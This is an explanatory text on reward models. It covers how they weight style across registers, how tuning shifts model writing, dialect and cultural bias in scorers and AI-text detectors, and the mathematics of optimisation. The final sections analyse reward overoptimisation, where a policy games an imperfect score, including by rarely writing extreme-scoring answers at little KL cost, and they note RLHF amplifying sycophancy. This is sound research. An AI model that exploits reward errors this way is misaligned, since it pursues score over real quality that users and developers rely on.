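A reward model learns its weights from data, so it could in principle value a feature differently in each register. An invented example shows when it will fail to. Suppose that every preference pair contains one hedged answer and one plain answer, equally good otherwise. Annotators prefer the hedged answer 65% of the time on medical questions, where doubt is often warranted, and 35% of the time on arithmetic. If 80% of the pairs are arithmetic, the hedged answer wins this share of the time overall:

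0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.41

For a scorer with only this feature, the formula log(p / (1 − p)) gives the best weights, as it did for lists:

| Pairs | Hedged answer preferred | Best weight on hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 65% | +0.62 |
| Arithmetic | 35% | −0.62 |
| All together | 41% | −0.36 |

A scorer with one global weight subtracts 0.36 points from a hedged medical answer when it should add 0.62. It always ranks the plain answer first, so it agrees with annotators on only 35% of medical pairs. Its overall accuracy is 59%, compared with 65% for a scorer with separate weights, so a developer who looked only at the overall figure could easily miss the problem. The training signal for correcting it is also weak, because separate weights would reduce the average loss only from 0.68 to 0.65. Training on equal numbers of medical and arithmetic pairs would bring the global weight to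 zero, which is wrong for both.

The remedy is an interaction, a term that lets the value of hedging depend on the prompt:

r = a · h + b · h · m

Here h is 1 if the answer hedges and m is 1 if the question is medical. The best values are a = −0.62 and b = 1.24, so hedging adds 0.62 to the score on medical questions. A term for m alone would not change which answer scores higher, because it would add the same amount to both answers in a pair.

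A neural reward model reads the prompt and can learn such an interaction without anyone specifying it, but only from suitable data. In the update rule for a simple scorer, b changes only when h · m differs between the two answers, which requires a medical pair with one hedged answer and one plain one. If every medical answer in the data is hedged, b never changes, and the scorer applies the arithmetic penalty for hedging to medicine too. A neural network trained on such data must rely on what it learned in pretraining and what it generalises from other prompts.

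A single feature requires little data. With 100 suitable medical pairs, the standard error of the medical weight is 1 / √(100 × 0.65 × 0.35), or 0.21, which is small enough to distinguish a bonus of 0.62 from a penalty. But Biber's 67 features and 23 registers make 1,541 combinations, and ordinary text provides little evidence on many of them. For example, few contracts contain contractions.

Nieth and colleagues pooled registers for a different task. They trained linear classifiers on Biber's 67 features to distinguish human text from language model text. Classifiers trained on a single register were 92.0% to 98.8% accurate, but one trained on all five registers was 88.1% accurate, despite having more training data. Reward models do learn some interactions between register and features, such as Skywork-Llama-8B's special preference for lists in how-to guides.

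### How tuned models write

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, gave six language models roughly 500 words of a human text and asked for 500 more in the same style, then compared the result with the human's next 500 words. The texts ranged from academic papers to podcast transcripts and film scripts. Four of the models had been instruction-tuned, meaning trained further to follow requests. They used nominalisations at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate, and present participial clauses, as in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring", at 2 to 5 times. The other two, base versions of Llama 3 without this training, stayed much closer to the human rates.

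GPT-4o used passives without a stated agent at about half the human rate, so tuned models do not simply write more formally. Their pronoun use, however, shifts towards impersonal writing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports 50% fewer pronouns in essays written with language models than in people's own essays. Even when making minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%, whereas people revising their essays typically changed the frequency of any word class by less than 5%.

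Whether a shift toward the style of language models is a fault depends on the register the writer is aiming for. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (Colando, Franke and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,619 data analysis reports by undergraduates from 2021 to 2025. After language models became common, the students' style became more like that of the models, but also more like that of published statisticians.

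Milička and colleagues also asked models to continue human texts, testing 16 models in English and Czech. Most made English texts more informational on the first dimension and more explicit in their references on the third. One base model matched human English best overall, and another matched it best on the third dimension. Compared with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that simply continues text, the chat version shifted fiction considerably on the first two dimensions but left press and academic writing, where an informational style is already normal, almost unchanged.

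A model's register depends on its system prompt as well as its training. When Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long system prompt that ChatGPT used, its style was closer to GPT-4's than to its own style with a short instruction.

Models departed further from human style in Czech, where the best one had an overall distance of nearly 40, about the same as the worst in English. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the Czech total combines eight dimensions and the English one six, and because the calculation divides each shift by a standard error, which shrinks as the number of texts grows.

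In both of these studies, the opening of a human text showed the model which register to use. Nieth and colleagues instead gave seven instruction-tuned models only a description of the situation, such as who was talking and about what, and asked them to write in five registers. They measured the distance between the models' and the humans' distributions of all 67 features. In every register, every model was further from a human sample than two human samples typically were from each other. The gap was largest in spoken conversation, where all the models were too informational, and including up to three human examples in the prompt helped only slightly. Qwen models came closest to humans in conversation, fiction and news, and Apertus in academic introductions and how-to articles.

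The same construction may be too common in some registers and too rare in others. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) counted sentences of the form "not X but Y", and close variants, in human texts and in the output of three Claude models. In speeches, the models used them 33.5 times per 10,000 words, compared with 14.9 for human speakers. In informal answers to questions, the models used them 1.3 times per 10,000 words, compared with 8.2 for humans. There was no significant difference in argument, journalism or encyclopedic prose.

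The evidence for both differences is weak. Their p-values are 0.03 and 0.05, and neither would remain significant after correcting for the seven genres tested. The human speeches are also a century or more old. Boggia checked an Italian version of the detector by hand and found that 82% of its matches in model text were genuine, but only 17% of its matches in human text. If the English version has similar error rates, the genuine counts in speeches would be about 27 for the models and 2.5 for people, a much larger gap than in the raw figures. In informal answers they would be about 1.1 and 1.4, so the models' apparent underuse almost disappears.

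In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) looked at constructions that psychologists have linked to slower reading, such as strings of three or more nouns, nouns turned into verbs ("calendar it") and inanimate subjects with verbs that normally take a living subject. They translated model-written sentences into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but replaces the wording. Nearly all the recent models used rare word sequences more often than the paraphrases did. Machine translation favours common wording, so some drop in rare sequences is expected for any text, but the drop was small or absent for the Llama models and for the base version of Olmo, an open model. The differences between the originals and the paraphrases were larger in chat and coding than in essays.

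Harder constructions don't always make a whole text slower to read. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) compares 496 human articles with rewrites by language models, using reading times predicted by a model trained on eye-tracking data. The rewrites have slightly lower total reading times but higher times per word.

### Instruction tuning and reward models

The comparisons of base and tuned models are good evidence that some training after pretraining changes a model's register. They don't show that reward models are responsible, because instruction tuning involves more than training on preferences. Reinhart and colleagues say they can't identify the cause more precisely because developers don't publish the details.

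Some of the changes probably come from a source other than human feedback. In the Olmo family, Clark and colleagues found that the difference from the paraphrases grew from the base model to the instruction-tuned one and again to the reasoning model. They suspect the cause is training with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct and nobody judges how it reads. To test one possible mechanism, they rewarded a small Qwen model for turning structured data into correct English sentences and penalised length. Without a KL penalty, the model dropped the optional "that" in over 98% of cases, and it also dropped "that" in constructions it hadn't been trained on. They consider human feedback a less likely source of the compression because training on it has tended to lengthen answers.

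In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) tested how reward models score the phrase "rather than". Its rate in papers on language processing rose from 0.13 per 1,000 words in 2019 to 0.99 in 2026. They took 424 sentences containing the phrase, most from 2026 papers, and deleted the "rather than" clause from each. Four Skywork V2 reward models all gave the originals higher average scores, by 0.83 to 2.46 points. Replacing the deleted clause with one of the same length but no contrast recovered more than half of that difference, but the originals still scored 0.26 to 1.13 points higher.

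Zamaraeva and colleagues examined preference data from general assistant requests. In the two datasets with human raters, "rather than" raised a response's odds of being chosen by 37% and 24% after controlling for length. In a chat, rejecting an alternative can come across as careful. In the 2026 papers, two experienced reviewers found 11.5% and 8.3% of the uses annoying, and three of the four reward models gave an even larger bonus to the uses that annoyed the first reviewer. The models seem to have carried a preference from one register into another, but the experiment can't rule out that the models were rewarding the specific content of the deleted clauses.

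Rewarding "rather than" also doesn't guarantee that training will make it more common. Zamaraeva and colleagues also generated papers with versions of an open model, Tülu 3 8B, from three successive training stages. The phrase was no more common after preference training than before it, although these runs were small.

In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) used the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y" to test whether scorers respond to context. They classified 307 uses by commercial models by whether the context called for the correction. For example, "The bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O" helps someone who upgraded the CPU and saw no improvement, but is unnecessary if nobody suspected the CPU. In 52.8% of cases, the correction was accurate but unneeded. Even in those cases, three of five reward models preferred the original to a reordered "Y, not X" in 68% to 77%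 of non-tied comparisons. A fourth preferred the original less strongly, and the fifth preferred the reordered version.

Two LLM judges compared the original answers with the versions that kept only Y and with the reordered versions. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average preference for the original differed by at most 0.005 between corrections the context called for and corrections it gave no reason to make, and none of these differences was distinguishable from zero. The judges apparently gave the construction the same weight in both situations, as a scorer with one global weight would. However, Claude Sonnet 5.5 supplied the initial labels for what the context called for, and any mistakes that survived the researchers' audit would make a real difference harder to detect.

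## How dialect, culture and personal style change the score

Register changes with the situation, but people tend to carry their dialect, cultural background and writing habits from one situation to the next. These affect the same feature counts as register does, so they can change the score as if they were differences in quality.

African American Language (AAL), a dialect that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak, has its own grammar. For example, speakers can leave out "is", as in "If the chain still squeaky, add another drop of oil." In mainstream American English, a missing "is" is usually a slip. In mainstream training text, it will appear mostly in careless answers, which tend to lose comparisons, so a reward model trained on that text will give it a negative weight. Correcting that weight would require preference pairs with good answers in AAL, which are rare. In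 *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) ran a dialect classifier on the public preference data behind 13 reward models. The average AAL score for each model's data was between 0.05 and 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for a collection of human-written AAL texts.

Pretrained language models also predict AAL less well. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave nine models the same reasoning problems in both dialects. Their average loss per token was about 0.56 higher on the AAL versions, so a typical token was about 1.75 times less probable. If reward models give higher scores to predictable text, as Zhang and colleagues found helpfulness ratings do, they will score AAL lower even if no annotator dislikes it.

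### Lower scores, worse rankings and pressure on the policy

In the bicycle example, the sound answer A scored 2.0 and the bad answer B scored 1.2. Suppose a reward model subtracts 0.5 from any answer in AAL. If both answers are in AAL, they score 1.5 and 0.7. Both score lower for the same content, but A still leads by 0.8, so the ranking is correct.

A reward model's accuracy at ranking two responses falls only if the dialect changes their scores by different amounts. For instance, if the better response loses 1.0 point and the worse one loses nothing, the worse one will score higher if the original gap was less than 1.0 point.

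The uniform penalty of 0.5 does matter when a policy could write answer A in either dialect. The mainstream version scores higher, so training makes it more common, even in replies to users who write in AAL.

### Testing reward models on AAL

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 preference pairs from RewardBench. They translated the prompts and responses into African American Language (AAL) with software that applies ten rules of grammar and ten rules for spelling words as speakers pronounce them. AAL-speaking linguistics students had rated the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but only 3.01 for naturalness.

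All 17 models ranked the translated responses less accurately. Average accuracy fell from 78% to 74%. Individual models dropped by 1 to 7 points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one example, a user asks for their partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a polite refusal above the answer "1234" when the texts were in mainstream English, but scored "1234" higher when they were in AAL.

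This example also shows a problem with the method. The software changed several words of the refusal, including "the" to "deh", but had nothing to change in "1234". A penalty for unfamiliar spelling would therefore lower only the refusal's score, and could reverse the ranking even if the reward model recognised harmful answers as well as before. In several of the other published failures, the wrongly preferred answer is also a number or a one-line refusal. The translations also contain errors that any reader might mark down, such as "manned" for "manage". Mire and colleagues selected these cases to illustrate failures, so the cases don't show how much of the 4-point drop comes from unequal changes or translation errors.

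Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of the same response in the two dialects. On the machine-translated data, all 17 models scored the mainstream versions higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. The researchers then repeated the comparison on 2,365 human-written AAL texts, mostly tweets, which people had translated into mainstream English. Six models scored the mainstream English higher, nine scored the AAL higher and two showed no significant difference. Human translation avoids the software's errors, but the researchers rely mainly on the machine-translated data because tweets without a prompt are unlike the responses that reward models normally score.

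To test whether reward models would push a policy toward mainstream English, the researchers kept a prompt in African American Language (AAL) fixed and changed only the dialect of the response. Every model scored the mainstream English response higher, by an average of 0.57 standard deviations, compared with an average of 0.62 when the prompt was in mainstream English. The bonus for mainstream English was nearly the same whichever dialect the user wrote in, much as it would be if the models applied a single global weight to dialect.

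Such a bonus isn't necessarily a fault. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated an AAL chatbot less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. Other studies they cite describe AAL speakers' frustration at having to switch to mainstream English to get good results from language technology. Mire and colleagues argue that AAL speakers should help decide how such systems talk. A loss of accuracy is harder to defend, because it gives AAL speakers worse answers whichever dialect they prefer to read.

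LLM judges can also score AAL lower. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), language models scored paired AAL and mainstream tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and sophistication. They gave the lowest sophistication score to AAL tweets 2,576 more times than to the mainstream versions. The bias grew when the models saw both versions together, which is how developers often use LLM judges.

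### A preference that changes direction

Yang's results weaken the case for a general bias against AAL. Yang tested ten reward models, including four from the Skywork V2 family, on 1,200 reasoning problems written in both mainstream English and AAL. The models scored the same correct response to both versions of each problem. Eight models' average scores differed significantly between the dialects. Five of them gave higher scores when the problem was in mainstream English, and three when it was in AAL.

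The direction also depended on the task:

| Task | Mainstream score minus AAL score |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

Two reward models from the Allen Institute for AI also differed, although both were built on 8-billion-parameter Llama models. The gap was +0.41 for the one built on the base version and −0.19 for the one built on the instruction-tuned version.

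Low scores for individual dialect words can't explain these results. Yang collected tokens that appeared only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", and others that appeared only in the mainstream texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The reward models scored each one as an answer to Christian and colleagues' question about the greatest thing ever. Across AAL and four other dialects, the dialect-only tokens scored 0.55 points higher on average, so a reward model can give dialect words higher scores in isolation and still penalise a full text in the same dialect. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dialect, because "Calculate" is a strange answer to that question in any dialect, and the mainstream tokens may include more technical vocabulary.

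Yang's results don't refute Mire and colleagues' finding that reward models favour mainstream responses, because the two studies changed different things. Mire and colleagues changed the response, whereas Yang changed the problem, which the policy doesn't control. Preference pairs don't fix how the scores for one prompt compare with those for another, so a gap of 0.43 between two versions of a problem may have no effect on the policy. But Mire and colleagues' finding depends on machine-translated text, and the preference was inconsistent on human-written text. Testing it properly would require pairs of responses that AAL speakers had written to realistic prompts.

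The dialect of a question affects how well language models answer it. Yang tested eight models, including GPT-5.5, and their accuracy was 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points lower when the problems were written in African American Language (AAL). In another experiment with nine smaller models, feeding in the text as single characters did not consistently narrow the gap, so the way models split unfamiliar spellings into tokens can't fully explain it.

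### Cues that reverse between cultures

The same word can also signal different things in different cultures. In *Culture moderates changes in linguistic self-presentation and detail provision when deceiving others*, Taylor, Larner and colleagues (2017) expected liars to avoid "I" only in individualist cultures, where people mainly protect themselves. In collectivist cultures, which put more weight on the group, liars may use "I" more to keep family and friends out of the story.

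The researchers recruited 320 people in North West England, 80 from each of four groups: Black African, South Asian, White European and White British. Each participant wrote one true and one false statement in English, about either experiences or opinions. The researchers told participants that they would earn money for themselves and their community centre if they fooled a partner.

Taylor and colleagues compared each person's lie with the same person's true statement. In lies about experiences, first-person pronouns rose most among Black African participants and fell most among White British ones, while third-person pronouns showed roughly the opposite trend. A scorer that treats "I" as a sign of honesty would therefore tend to favour liars in the first group and honest people in the second. The effect was small, with a correlation of about 0.15 between cultural group and the change in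 first-person pronouns, and it was absent in lies about opinions. Taylor and colleagues doubt that an interviewer would notice it.

Attempts to find the same pattern in existing datasets have had mixed results. *Deception Detection in Text and Its Relation to the Cultural Dimension* (Papantoniou, Papadakos and colleagues, 2021) analysed eleven datasets in five languages from six countries. Its best comparison is between essays by Americans and Indians, who wrote in English on the same three topics under the same instructions. Fifteen features differed significantly between true and false essays in the American set, but only three did in the Indian set. First-person pronouns were more common in the Americans' true essays, but their frequency did not differ significantly between the Indians' true and false essays, so the cue disappeared but did not reverse.

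The pronoun pattern did reverse within the United States. First-person pronouns were more common in the deceptive texts in both the fake hotel reviews discussed earlier and made-up stories from a radio quiz. Culture is therefore only one factor that can change how pronoun use relates to deception, and the type of text may matter as much. Comparisons between countries are also hard to interpret because most of the datasets differ in language, topic and collection method too.

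People also find it harder to recognise lies across cultures. In three studies that Papantoniou and colleagues review, participants recognised lies 54% to 59% of the time within their own culture and 49% to 51% of the time across cultures, where guessing would give 50%.

Some cues are more consistent across cultures. In the interviews reported in *Cross cultural verbal cues to deception*, honest participants gave an average of 67 details about events, while liars gave 24. The gap was large for British participants and for South Asian participants speaking either their first or second language. Details may carry over better than pronouns because they are part of what a person says rather than how they say it. However, the liars had to answer an interviewer's questions, and a writer with time to prepare could invent more details.

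### Second-language writers and AI detectors

Speaking a second language takes extra effort, which can make an honest account simpler and less detailed. Velutharambath and colleagues point out that such an account may resemble a deceptive one. *Cultural differences in the efficacy of unexpected questions, sketching, and timeline methods* notes that human observers tend to think non-native speakers are lying even when they are telling the truth.

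Much of the evidence on how automatic scorers treat second-language writing comes from detectors of AI-generated text. Like reward models, these detectors turn wording into a score, and their mistakes are easy to identify when researchers know a person wrote the text. In 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that English learners had written for a language test. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but they made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders.

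*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which reprints this study, describes a test of what caused the false alarms. They fell significantly when ChatGPT changed the learners' word choices to sound more native, and rose when it simplified the words in the American essays.

Liang and colleagues attributed the detectors' errors to the low perplexity of the learners' writing, meaning that a language model could easily predict the words. Learners with a small vocabulary use common words, and the detectors classified predictable text as machine-written. African American Language (AAL) is less predictable than mainstream English, so a scorer that favours predictable text may give it lower scores. Learners may lose marks instead if the scorer penalises predictable text.

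Newer studies disagree about how common the problem is. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites work by Stowe and colleagues in which sixteen systems were more likely to label learners' essays as machine-written. But Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, found no systematic bias against non-native writers of Czech in three families of detectors. The non-native texts were no more predictable than the native ones, and the current detectors worked without relying on perplexity. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) points out that the 2023 dataset was small and that carefully developed detectors need not have this bias.

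Comparing native and non-native writers can also mix language background with other differences. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* suggests that part of the apparent effect may come from each group's writing conditions. Learners' essays often come from timed tests with set topics, which could make anyone's writing more uniform.

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided such differences by comparing two versions of the same document. They ran 13 detectors on 135,389 manuscripts by non-native speakers, mostly academic, and on versions corrected by professional editors. For manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT was in wide use, they counted any AI label as a false alarm.

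| Detector | False alarms before editing | False alarms after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |

After editing, MAGE scored the manuscripts as more human and Fast-DetectGPT scored them as more machine-written, although the author and content of each manuscript stayed the same. The change was large enough to matter in practice for only seven of the detectors. A detector that flags every manuscript probably has a badly chosen threshold, so the highest rates in the table are weak evidence about second-language writing. One of the study's authors works for the company that did the editing. Park and colleagues had no manuscripts by native writers for comparison, so their experiment shows that the detectors respond to style but doesn't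 measure bias against non-native writers.

*Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) finds that even detectors trained on labelled examples mostly measure how typical a text is. If a group's writing is unusually typical, removing the bias against that group would also remove much of the information the detector uses, so careful training may not be enough to fix the bias.

### Comparing people with themselves

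Some writing habits come from neither a dialect nor a second language. Autistic people have reported being falsely accused of using AI, and one student suggested her "formulaic" style was the reason. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran a detector from 2019 on about 33,000 Reddit posts, all cut to 300 words. It flagged 1.7% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.2% of posts from general forums. The posts from the autism forums were no more predictable on average, so perplexity doesn't explain the difference. Posting in such a forum is only rough evidence that someone is autistic, and newer detectors may behave differently.

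Individuals also differ within any group, often by more than the effect a detector looks for. In the study by Taylor and colleagues, true statements averaged 157 words and false ones 139, but the standard deviation was about 80 words for each kind. Most of this variation came from stable differences between people. The reported statistics imply a correlation of about 0.77 between the lengths of one person's two statements. That corresponds to a standard deviation of about 69 words between people's usual lengths, and only 38 words around a person's own usual length.

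Suppose we have one true statement and one false one, and guess that the longer one is true. If two strangers wrote them, the difference in length has a standard deviation of about 111 words. Assuming the difference follows a bell curve with a mean of 18 words, the guess is right Φ(18/111), or 56%, of the time. If the same person wrote both, their usual length cancels out and the standard deviation falls to about 54 words, so the guess is right Φ(18/54), or 63%, of the time.

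Usually only one statement is in doubt. Comparing its length with the average for other people would correctly classify it as honest or deceptive about 54% of the time. Comparing it with a long record of the same person's honest statements would raise this to about 59%. Length would still be a weak cue, and the earlier statements would have to be in a similar register.

Familiarity may help human judges in the same way. In the radio quiz that Papantoniou and colleagues analysed, contestants hear three stories and pick the one they think is true. They were right 68% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing. The panel of storytellers has barely changed over the years, and Papantoniou and colleagues suggest that listeners may have learned the panellists' habits. Some contestants may also have recognised the true story from the news.

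The natural baseline for a tuned language model is the same model before tuning, answering the same prompts. For example, comparing the two shows how many lists tuning added. If the model already used many lists, someone who compared it with human writers instead would wrongly attribute those lists to the reward model as well.

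## What optimisation does to an imperfect feature

Simple algebra predicts which features of a language model's answers will change most during tuning. It also shows why optimising against a partly correct score can improve answers at first and then make them worse.

### Choosing the best of N

Best-of-N sampling is the easiest case because the language model doesn't change. For a model's answers to one prompt, score and quality can each be measured in standard deviations from their averages. If the two are jointly normal with correlation ρ, both follow bell curves, and answers with a score of s have an average quality of ρs. Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring answer, so the expected quality of its pick is ρ times the pick's expected score.

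That expected score is the average maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve, which is 1.77 for N = 16. If ρ is 0.1, the winner is only 0.18 standard deviations better than an average answer.

| N | Gain in score | Gain in quality if ρ = 0.1 | Gain in quality if ρ = 0.5 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.18 | 0.88 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.23 | 1.17 | 3.17 |
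| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.32 | 1.62 | 5.91 |

The last column is log N − (N − 1)/N, the standard formula for how far selection moves the distribution of answers. With ρ = 0.1, gaining one standard deviation of quality would take a score ten standard deviations above average, which would require sampling roughly 10²³ answers.

The same rule applies to any other feature. If length has a correlation of 0.9 with the score, the highest-scoring of 16 answers will be about 1.6 standard deviations longer than average.

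*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a version of this rule for a score that equals quality plus independent noise. Each extra point of score brings Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)) points of quality. If the two variances are equal, quality rises half as much as the score. Under these assumptions, selecting on a noisy score improves quality less than the score suggests, but never lowers it. In the paper's experiments, quality did fall as the score rose, so noise of this kind can't be the whole explanation.

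### The best policy under a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, the policy maximises the average of r − β · log(π / π_ref). Since r equals β · log(exp(r/β)), we can combine the two terms into

−β · log( π / (π_ref · exp(r/β)) )

Let Z be the sum of π_ref · exp(r/β) over all possible answers. Dividing by Z turns π_ref · exp(r/β) into a probability distribution, π*, and the average becomes β · log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. Only the divergence depends on the policy, and it is zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore

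π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The ideal policy's probability for each answer is the frozen copy's probability times exp(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the frozen copy writes only the two bicycle answers, each half the time. The reward model scores answer A 0.8 points higher, so at β = 1 the ideal policy writes A 69% of the time, which is also the share of annotators the reward model predicts will pick it. At β = 0.1 the policy writes A 99.97% of the time.

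Optimisation amplifies the effect of small bonuses in the same way. A 52.4% choice rate, like the one for overused words, corresponds to a weight of 0.10. Suppose the frozen copy writes the version of an answer rich in overused words 1% of the time, and the versions are otherwise equal. At β = 0.02, the bonus multiplies the odds of that version by exp(0.10/0.02), or 148, and its share rises to 60% if training reaches the optimum.

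### How far each feature moves

Now let the score be a weighted sum of features that are normally distributed under the frozen copy. For a single feature f with mean m, standard deviation s and weight w, the new density is proportional to

exp( −(f − m)² / (2s²) + w f / β )

Completing the square turns the exponent into −(f − m − s²w/β)² / (2s²) plus a constant. This is the old bell curve, moved by s²w/β and otherwise unchanged. For several features with covariance matrix Σ and a list of weights w, the same step, which Lamparth and colleagues also use, gives

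change in the feature means = Σw / β

If the features are uncorrelated, each moves by its variance times its weight, divided by β. Doubling a feature's weight doubles the movement, but doubling its standard deviation quadruples it. Optimisation therefore acts most on features that already vary widely in the policy's outputs, since moving those by a given amount adds little KL divergence. If a model's answers to one question range from a sentence to a page but vary much less in soundness, even a modest weight on length can have a large effect.

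This doesn't require a normal distribution. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version for any bounded feature. When the penalty is strong, the feature's average changes by approximately the covariance between the feature and the score under the frozen copy, divided by β. For a yes-or-no feature that appears in a share p of answers, the change is also proportional to p(1 − p), so it is largest when p is 1/2.

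A list bonus of 0.64 at β = 1 raises the share of answers with lists from 50% to 65%. If the share starts at 1%, the same bonus raises it only to 1.9%. With a weaker penalty, the approximation fails because exp(r/β) gives more and more weight to the highest scores. Shapira and colleagues point out that a few rare answers with extreme scores can then reverse the direction of the change.

### A worked case

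The following numbers are an illustration and don't describe any real model. Let the score have a weight of 0.46 on substance and 0.22 on length, the values from the earlier example of a scorer that sees substance through noise. Across the policy's answers, substance has a standard deviation of 0.5 and length has one of 2, and the two are uncorrelated. True quality is

quality = substance − 0.1 × length²

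with length measured from its starting average. The starting length is ideal, and deviations in either direction do increasing harm.

At β = 1, average substance rises by 0.25 × 0.46, or 0.115, and average length by 4 × 0.22, or 0.88. The spread of lengths stays the same, so the extra harm from length is 0.1 × 0.88², or 0.077. Quality rises by 0.115 − 0.077, or about 0.04. At β = 0.5, both averages rise twice as much, but the extra harm from length is four times as great, so quality falls to about 0.08 below its starting level.

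| β | Substance | Length | Score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.06 | +0.44 | +0.12 | +0.04 |
| 1 | +0.115 | +0.88 | +0.25 | +0.04 |
| 0.5 | +0.23 | +1.76 | +0.49 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | +0.46 | +3.52 | +0.99 | −0.78 |

Quality peaks near β = 1.35, while the score keeps rising. Nearly four-fifths of the rise in score comes from length, although its weight is less than half that of substance, because length varies more. If length had a standard deviation of 0.5, like substance, quality at β = 0.5 would rise by 0.23. Quality can fall without bizarre output, since the average answer at β = 0.5 is less than one standard deviation longer than at the start.

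### What turns a gain into a loss

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Gao and colleagues trace the familiar wording to a 1996 text by Keith Hoskin. They explain their results using a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018), which distinguishes selecting on noise from more damaging failures.

One of these, extremal Goodhart, occurs when the relation between a feature and quality changes outside the range of the training data. If longer answers were better throughout the training set, a reward model may keep rewarding length well after extra words stop helping. The worked case includes a change of this kind.

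Rare answers can cause the same problem. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with only three possible answers:

| Answer | Starting probability | True acceptability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Rare and bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Score and acceptability have a correlation of 0.88 across the starting answers, so the reward model looks excellent. Best-of-4 sampling raises average acceptability from 0.74 to 0.84, mostly by avoiding the mediocre answer. But larger samples are more likely to include the rare answer, and best-of-N sampling selects it whenever it appears. Average acceptability falls to 0.76 at N = 16 and 0.47 at N = 100.

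Developers usually test a reward model on a fixed set of responses, called the audit distribution. In this example, the model would score well in an audit on typical answers, because the answer that makes it fail is only 2% of the set.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured a rise and fall of this kind on questions with checkable answers. A small Llama model wrote up to 512 solutions to each problem, and an OpenAssistant reward model chose among them. On grade-school arithmetic, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 solutions. On harder reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

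Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to atypical answers, on which the reward model is unreliable. To test this, they trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers, then used its prediction error as a measure of strangeness. Subtracting a penalty for strangeness from the score raised accuracy on arithmetic at N = 512 to 81.1%. On the harder tasks, choosing answers by low strangeness alone gave 22.1% accuracy, higher than choosing by the reward model's score at any N. That supports their explanation, but it also suggests that this reward model's scores were of little use on those tasks.

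Quality can also suffer when a feature correlates with quality in the training data but not in the policy's own answers. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "causal Goodhart" for selecting on a feature that accompanies quality without causing it, as length often does.

The worked case set the correlation between substance and length to zero, whereas the earlier example assumed 0.4. The two could differ because the training data may come from many writers, the better of whom wrote more, while a single policy's long answers may be no more informative than its short ones. With a correlation of 0.4, pressure on length would also select answers with more substance. Quality would then rise by 0.09 at β = 1, over twice as much as before, and fall by only 0.05 at β = 0.5. Reinforcement learning can weaken the correlation further if the policy learns to pad its answers.

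### Errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty may also fail when a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso treat the score as quality plus error and consider heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. They prove that if quality isn't also heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence from the starting model, while being no better than it.

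Such a policy behaves as before nearly all the time and occasionally writes an answer with a huge score. To raise the average score by one point, it must write answers that score t about 1/t of the time. If the frozen copy reaches that score with probability P(t), the cost in KL divergence is about

(1/t) · log( (1/t) / P(t) )

With a heavy tail such as P(t) = 1/t³, the KL divergence needed to exploit extreme answers falls from 0.09 at t = 100 to 0.002 at t = 10,000. With a normal tail, it rises from about 50 to about 5,000 over the same range, so the policy does much better to shift its whole distribution slightly.

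Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises quality without limit if error and quality are independent, both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit.

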